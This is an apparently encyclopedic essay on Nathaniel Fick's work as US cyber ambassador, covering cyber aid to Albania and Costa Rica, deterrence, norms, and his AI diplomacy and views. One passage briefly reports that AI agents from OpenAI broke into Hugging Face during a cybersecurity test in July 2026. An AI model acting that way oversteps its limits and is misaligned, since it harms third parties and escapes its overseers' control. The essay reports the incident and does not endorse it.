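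The weakness of the idea was that the United States was asking its partners to trust American technology companies before it had passed the privacy protections that might have justified that trust. Tomicah Tillemann of the investment firm Haun Ventures had raised the problem with Fick at the Council on Foreign Relations a year before the strategy came out. Tillemann said people had a choice between a Chinese model that collects their data to manipulate them politically and an American one that collects it to manipulate them commercially. Fick agreed that many people saw it that way. He pointed to Biden's call for a federal privacy law and said he was confident the country would get one, but Congress had not passed one when he left office.

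The strategy also came late. Fick told reporters in April 2023 that he went to sleep hearing a loud clock with about 20 months left, and he had eight months left when the strategy appeared. Love-Grayer told Congress in April 2025 that GAO had not assessed progress towards the strategy's goals, and that it was too early to tell whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results.

### Help after an attack

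In the summer of 2022, Iranian hackers knocked Albania's government services offline. Albania had given refuge to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. Albanians used the e-Albania website to pay taxes, get driving licences and register to vote. The United States had long encouraged countries to build such systems because they improve services and make corruption harder. Fick went to Tirana with the American ambassador to the UN to remind Iran that Albania belonged to NATO, and to organise help.

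Fick put the American aid at $25 million. The US ambassador to Albania said it was $50 million, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023), though the two may have counted different things. The diplomats arrived quickly, but the money came more slowly, and Fick said the technical help took months to follow.

Russian ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, hit Costa Rica's government in the spring of 2022 and led the president to declare a state of emergency. The United States sent some help early, but the White House did not announce its $25 million package until March 2023 (Watson, 2023, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support*). The package paid for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks. Ukraine got a further $37 million in cyber assistance that June.

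Fick told reporters that ordinary foreign aid moved too slowly for this purpose, and that much of it could not go to military or police organisations, which handle cyberattacks in many countries. Congress also earmarked a lot of it in advance. He wanted a separate account, like the one the government had used for counterterrorism after 2001. Congress created a fund in December 2023 and put $50 million into it the following March. With money from other laws, the bureau's aid accounts grew from $17 million to more than $90 million, according to The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses*. Chris Painter, the department's first cyber coordinator, recalled that in his day "you begged, borrowed and stole" for such money.

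Foreign governments asked for about $500 million in aid, most of which Fick had to refuse. He wanted to fund a few projects properly, without needing several agencies to approve each one. Requiring fewer approvals makes aid faster but also removes checks on whether the money is well spent. GAO had found in 2023 that the department had never fully evaluated whether its older programmes were helping foreign countries fight cybercrime.

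The bureau also set aside $10 million for a rapid-response programme called FALCON, which hired private specialists in advance so that they could leave within about 48 hours of a request. It was first used after ransomware hit RECOPE, Costa Rica's state oil company, on 27 November 2024. The Tico Times' *Major Cyberattack Disrupts Costa Rica RECOPE Digital Systems* (2024) reported that the company had switched to manual operations. Fick spoke to the country's president within hours, and a small team of officials and contractors arrived about 36 hours after the request. They stayed roughly ten days, removed the intruders, restored data from backups and continued to help online until mid-December. According to The Record's *Costa Rica refinery cyberattack was first deployment for new US response program*, the response cost about $500,000.

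Fick called it "digital solidarity in action". Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, said the Americans had "helped us tremendously" in identifying the attack. She blamed a gang called RansomHub, which had got in through a fraudulent e-mail, stayed for several months and demanded $5 million, which Costa Rica refused to pay. She also said Costa Rica's own preparations, such as keeping copies of important data on other servers, had made the response smoother.

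The improvement from months to 36 hours is real, but the comparison somewhat overstates it, because cleaning up one company is a smaller job than rebuilding a government's defences. FALCON was also not deployed a second time before Fick left.

### Rules and threats

Over about 20 years, diplomats at the UN produced the Framework for Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace. Under it, states agree that existing international law applies online, accept 11 voluntary norms of conduct and take steps to avoid misunderstandings. Every UN member has endorsed it. Fick, who inherited the framework, doubted that any other subject could get such agreement.

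Fick opposed starting again with a new treaty, which Russia wanted, because he thought Moscow and Beijing would use it to weaken existing human rights law. An article in Lawfare adds that a treaty would probably not improve the behaviour of states that break political promises, because they break binding treaties too. That argument is persuasive, but it is also a reason to expect little from applying existing law. Fick knew this and told the Senate that norms were better at uniting allies than at dissuading adversaries, a point he repeated for the next two years.

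Fick was stricter about targets. Drawing on his classics degree, he took two principles from just war theory: force must be proportionate, and civilians must not be targets. "We should not be holding civilian infrastructure at risk," he said, adding that the United States didn't. He considered military communications and supply lines different. He offered no evidence about American practice, most of which is secret, and acknowledged that targeting was outside his job.

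Fick said the United States was in a "25 year old deterrent hole". Rivals had used digital means to steal companies' secrets, interfere in elections and harass journalists because they knew they would get away with it. Deterrence, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, should draw on every kind of national power, from diplomacy and economic pressure to military force if necessary. He didn't think hacking them back was the answer. Deterrence also required governments to say publicly who had attacked them. Identifying attackers had become much easier technically, but many allies still found it politically awkward to name them.

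Some security specialists make a serious argument that deterrence doesn't apply to cyberspace at all. Deterrence works best against acts that are rare, obvious and enormous, such as an invasion. Most hostile hacking is constant and deniable, and attackers know that each theft is too small for a president to risk war over it. A threat of retaliation is therefore believable only for attacks that kill people or do comparable damage, which leaves out most of what Fick was complaining about. Attackers who stay below that level can also go slightly further each year, a danger Fick compared to a frog in slowly heating water.

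In an autumn 2024 interview with CyberScoop, *Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and 'urgent' — amid 'alarming' hybrid attacks*, Fick said that behind every connection is a person, and that people weigh what they could lose against what they could gain. This shows that deterrence is possible, but not what penalty would outweigh the value of a competitor's designs when the risk of punishment is low. By his own account, the United States had already been using indictments, sanctions and public accusations for most of a decade.

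His best example was Viasat, a satellite company that Russia attacked at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, with effects outside Ukraine. No similar attack followed, and Fick credited NATO's united response. He wouldn't say much more when asked what that response had been, so outsiders can't check whether he was right. He also gave other explanations for why cyberattacks had generally done less damage than people feared, including better defences and old equipment not connected to the internet. If those explanations are right, helping allies secure their networks may have done more for his first aim than threatening their attackers.

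Asked in 2023 whether deterrence worked well enough, Fick said "probably not". In autumn 2024 he called the pace of attacks that mix hacking with propaganda or physical force "alarming". There is little sign that deterrence improved while he was in office.

### After Fick

Soon after the Senate confirmed Fick, Axios' *State Department kicks off new cyber diplomacy endeavor* (2022) pointed out that nothing then stopped a new administration from dismantling his office. Fick urged the transition team to keep FALCON before he left on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That Friday, Secretary of State Marco Rubio froze nearly all foreign aid. The freeze halted the bureau's programmes, according to The Record's *Cyber diplomacy funding halted as US issues broad freeze on foreign aid*.

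Rubio announced an exemption for Costa Rica on a visit to San José in February, praising the country's firmness towards companies backed by China (VOA, 2025). The Cipher Brief's *USAID Cuts Demolish Cyber Assistance to U.S. Allies and Partners* says the funding also continued because it came through the State Department's new cyber fund rather than USAID, the aid agency the administration was cutting.

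A reorganisation in 2025 cut the bureau's staff and divided it into three, with some of its work going to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The officers it had trained were mostly outside the reorganisation, since they worked for embassies around the world. The ambassador's post stayed empty for more than 18 months. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, an official at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, by 51 votes to 47 in a package of more than 70 nominees. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, thought it unclear how much influence Cassady would have, because the reorganisation had changed the job.

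## AI diplomacy and his views on AI, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about two months after Fick took his oath, and AI soon became one of his main subjects. He already knew something about it from selling machine-learning software at Endgame. In *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024), an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast Tools and Weapons, Smith asked Fick for his biggest goals for 2024, and Fick put AI governance first.

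### What the bureau did

The White House made the most important American decisions on AI. On 21 July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, and on 30 October he signed an executive order on AI. Fick's job was to win foreign support for the same approach.

His clearest role was in the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, which held talks called the Hiroshima AI Process for much of 2023. The talks produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. Fick was in Kyoto that autumn to finalise an AI pact with the other G7 countries, according to POLITICO Tech's *Nathaniel Fick is America’s first tech ambassador. It’s a tricky job*. The State Department later told the Senate that the code's 11 principles drew directly on the American companies' commitments, which means that much of the code Fick helped to negotiate started with the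 White House.

Fick explained this work at a hearing on 15 November 2023, published in full in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). He dealt with other governments, while Matthew Graviss, who testified beside him, managed the State Department's own use of AI. By then Fick oversaw the special envoy's office for emerging technology as well as the bureau.

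The hearing also showed how much Fick did not control. Senator Robert Menendez asked how anyone would enforce a Chinese promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Fick called it exactly the right question and referred Menendez to colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether the US Trade Representative had consulted Fick before dropping American support for global rules on the free flow of data. "I read about the decision in the press, Senator," Fick said. Those rules were a major part of what he was promoting abroad.

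His other hearing that winter was only partly about AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Subcommittee Hearing Announcement* (2024) lists the hearing's subject as protecting emerging technologies in the Indo-Pacific. Fick's *Statement for the Record* (2024) mentions AI in describing technology talks with Singapore, South Korea and India, and a "Responsible AI Roadmap" that his bureau funded for policymakers in Southeast Asia. The U.S. House of Representatives transcript shows that the members mostly wanted to discuss undersea cables, investment and export controls.

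The department planned to spend at least $7.5 million over five years to help other countries use and govern AI. The money would come from a programme the bureau managed and was a small part of the bureau's total aid.

### Old institutions and new technology

Fick objected to a club of "techno-democracies" partly because of who would feel left out. He also gave the Defense Writers Group a more practical reason in April 2023. Governments like creating new bodies but almost never close old ones, he said, and every body takes money and officials' time. He preferred to put technology on the agenda of organisations that already worked.

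His example was the OECD. At a ministerial meeting in Spain, the United States and Britain had launched the Global Forum on Technology, where dozens of countries could discuss new technologies at an early stage. Fick hoped it would soon take up synthetic biology, the redesign of living things by altering their genes, because he feared China would use the same mix of theft and subsidy in that field that he blamed for Huawei's success. The forum was new, but it sat inside the OECD's secretariat, and Fick said it would add no overhead.

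"With breadth comes legitimacy," he said, but he admitted that working with many countries usually reduces speed and sometimes effect. The agreements of the next year fit that description. The G7 governments produced their code within months. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments, including China's, signed a declaration of principles. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States had drafted it, and Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador to the UN, presented it. The resolution had the widest support of the three agreements and imposed no legal obligations. Fick's part in it is unclear.

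Senator Ben Cardin asked in writing whether China belonged at Bletchley, given its use of AI to watch and repress Uyghurs and Tibetans. The department replied that Britain had chosen the guests, and that having China sign a text about human rights and transparency served American interests. That is a reasonable defence of talking to China, though a signature is weak evidence of what Beijing will do.

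Fick wanted all these efforts to converge on one policy framework. When Senator Todd Young pressed him on who would take part, he could offer only a general preference for existing groups, but he was probably right to prefer them. The G7 was already a small group that could move quickly, and the OECD a larger one. A separate group of a dozen democracies would have had no more power over China than either.

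### The compounding argument

Fick told the Defense Writers Group that AI differed from every other emerging technology because a capable AI system helps people build a more capable one, whereas a good firewall does not help anyone build a better firewall. He argued that early leads and disadvantages therefore compound, and that the gap "can become impossible to close". He concluded that the United States and its allies had to agree on norms early.

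The first step of the argument has held up well. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

The next step does not follow as easily. The test used here is inferred from later events and does not come from Fick. If two countries improve their AI at a speed that depends only on how good their AI already is, the country behind will pass through the same stages as the leader, always the same number of months later. If progress keeps speeding up, the gap in ability will grow, but the delay will stay the same. To lengthen the delay, the leader needs some other advantage, such as more chips. A follower that can copy the leader's methods will catch up.

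The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have so far stayed only some months behind the best public American models. Three and a half years after Fick described a gap that nobody could close, that lag seems too short to fit his description.

Fick said only that a gap could become permanent, and it still could. In his favour, the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap may be wider than it looks. A gap of a few months also matters more than it used to, because models now improve so quickly.

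Fick's favourite warning, about how Western companies lost the network equipment market to Huawei, suggests that a lead in AI could also be lost. Networks don't improve themselves, as AI might, but thieves can copy AI models too. Fick told the Senate that the threat to the most advanced systems was "very real", which is a good reason to doubt that any lead is safe.

### The drone comparison

In the same answer, Fick compared AI with drones. He said that around 2010, when the United States had a monopoly on drone technology, he had argued that it should set norms it would be willing to live by once others had drones too. "You can argue whether we did that or not," he added. He told the group that drones were a vivid example of what not to do. *Triage*, the Afghanistan paper he co-wrote in 2009, had called for narrower limits on American strikes in Pakistan.

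The predictions that a lead in AI could become unassailable and that AI will spread everywhere can both be true if the leader keeps advancing while everyone else gets what the leader had a year earlier. The norms would then govern capabilities that had already spread.

Fick was right about the spread. The moderator of the same briefing, whose new book covered drones, said that America had lost its monopoly and that nobody was in charge of defending the country against them. Fick later called Ukraine a "proving ground" for military technology, according to The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025). He expected software to be even harder to contain. He told the Senate that if a poor and isolated North Korea could build nuclear weapons under sanctions, building advanced software would be a lot easier. He still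 supported export controls on the best chips. The two positions are consistent, because a government can stop a chip at the border, and even a delay is useful in a race.

The comparison is much weaker as an argument for norms. If the United States failed to set good rules for drones, the history of drones is not evidence that good rules would have restrained anybody. Fick conceded that adversaries would not comply, but argued that a broad coalition with shared norms has the "moral authority" to call out those who break them. Senator James Risch was unconvinced and asked how anyone would get countries that misbehave in public to behave in a locked laboratory. FedScoop's *State Department officials say they’re trying to set the tone globally* also reported that senators doubted the department was doing enough to deter hostile states.

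AI also differs from armed drones in who controls it. The American government flew its own drones and could restrain itself by changing its orders. Private companies build and run the most advanced AI, so the United States can live by its own norms only if those companies follow them too.

### Voluntary commitments and law

Fick defended voluntary commitments by AI companies before the Senate in November 2023. "Voluntary equals innovation. Voluntary also equals speed," he said, arguing that companies could make commitments at once and that these would not slow them down in a race with China. He described the commitments as a first step, after which foreign companies would sign up and governments would turn them into codes of their own. He also saw a role for "appropriate regulation", as long as the health of the innovation economy came first.

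Fick's main example of bad regulation was the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to agreement. The EU had drafted it before ChatGPT appeared, so he thought it was already out of date. He also said the draft would hinder police cooperation, protect intellectual property poorly and discourage people from starting AI companies in Europe. He had made the case to President Emmanuel Macron in France the week before. The EU adopted the act in 2024.

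In June 2023, Fick said that the United States had less than a year to build a system for regulating and governing generative AI, according to The Record's *State Dept cyber ambassador calls for new AI regulations*. "If this is 1945, we don't have until 1957," he said, apparently referring to the year the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded. Congress passed no general AI law in that year or during the rest of his term. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day Fick left office.

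Fick had told Menendez that American foreign policy on any subject is rarely stronger than domestic policy on it. By that standard, weak domestic policy on AI limited his diplomacy.

In the June 2023 interview, he called Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic capable and trustworthy. He expected the danger to come instead from a "fifth model" made by a less trustworthy company, or from one that anyone could download. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of the four companies he had called trustworthy, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, which included one on security.

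A binding law might not have prevented that, but it could have let outsiders inspect the test beforehand or stop it, which a company's promise does not. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with government power to block dangerous training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Three years on, Washington still relies on companies' promises, which Fick called the first step.

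By November 2025, Fick sounded less comfortable with the companies. When an audience member at Dartmouth asked him about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, he said he was a "little queasy" about the power of technology companies because the private economy lacks the checks and balances of the political system. In the same talk, according to Dartmouth, he stressed the need for voluntary commitments, although his worry is a better argument for law.

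To keep the United States ahead, he also wanted a strong industrial policy, in which the government supports important industries, and taxes that encourage innovation. He was firmest on immigration. He said that immigrants had founded or funded many technology companies, and that the United States could not win a long technology competition without a steady stream of them. This is consistent with his view that talent decides the race, though it fits poorly with treating the race as purely national.

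### War and catastrophe

At the same talk, Fick rejected the idea that AI would let armies fight without killing people or would limit harm to civilians. "I don't buy it," he said, and called high-tech war "brutal and ugly and painful". His own experience at Qalat Sukkar partly supports this view. Better sensors might have distinguished shepherds' canes from rifles, but they would not have changed the order to treat everyone there as hostile. AI could still reduce some mistakes, which his remark doesn't rule out. He told the Senate that any lethal system must keep a human in the loop.

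Fick appears to have said little on record about AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. At an event in June 2023, he named disinformation as the near-term risk that most concerned him, with the 2024 election coming. The Record reported that he worried "much more deeply" about autonomous weapons, biotechnology and, to some extent, cybersecurity. In each case, he was mainly describing what people might do with AI. MeriTalk reported that he also said at the event that he was excited about AI that writes software with fewer bugs.

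Ravi Agrawal, the editor of Foreign Policy, asked Fick in a video interview how the United States could regulate a technology that its builders warned could end humanity. Smith raised the subject again in January 2024, citing claims that AI would save the planet or kill everyone. Fick replied that good days are never as good as they seem, nor bad days as bad, and that he would set aside both "the most utopian highs and the most dire lows". He would also discount people who were "patently talking their own book", or arguing for whatever profits them.

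The second rule is sensible, though he was explaining it to the president of a company that sells AI. The first is only a rule of thumb. It suits a diplomat looking for agreement, but how extreme an outcome is provides only weak evidence of how likely it is, and someone planning for disasters can't leave out the worst ones.

### Cerberus and CNAS

Fick went back to investing less than a year after leaving government. Cerberus (2025) announced on 3 December 2025 that it had made him chief strategy officer for equities. The firm manages about $70 billion. Fick helps choose investments for its private equity and venture capital funds, including one strategy devoted to supply chains and national security. He praised Cerberus for preparing for "a new era of technology- and mission-driven investing".

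In February 2026 he also rejoined CNAS, the think tank he had once run, as a distinguished senior fellow in its technology and national security programme. CNAS (2026) said he would support its research and recommendations on maintaining American leadership in important technologies. It also described his work at Cerberus as investing in companies "critical to national security and resilience".

The two jobs overlap because Cerberus's investments could gain if Washington spends more on domestic suppliers or defence technology, as Fick has long wanted. He held most of these opinions well before he joined the firm, so it would be unfair to attribute them to his salary. But he now has a financial interest of his own, and readers can discount anything he writes for CNAS, as he recommended doing with Smith's views. Neither announcement covers his views on AI, so the Dartmouth talk is his latest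 known public account of them.
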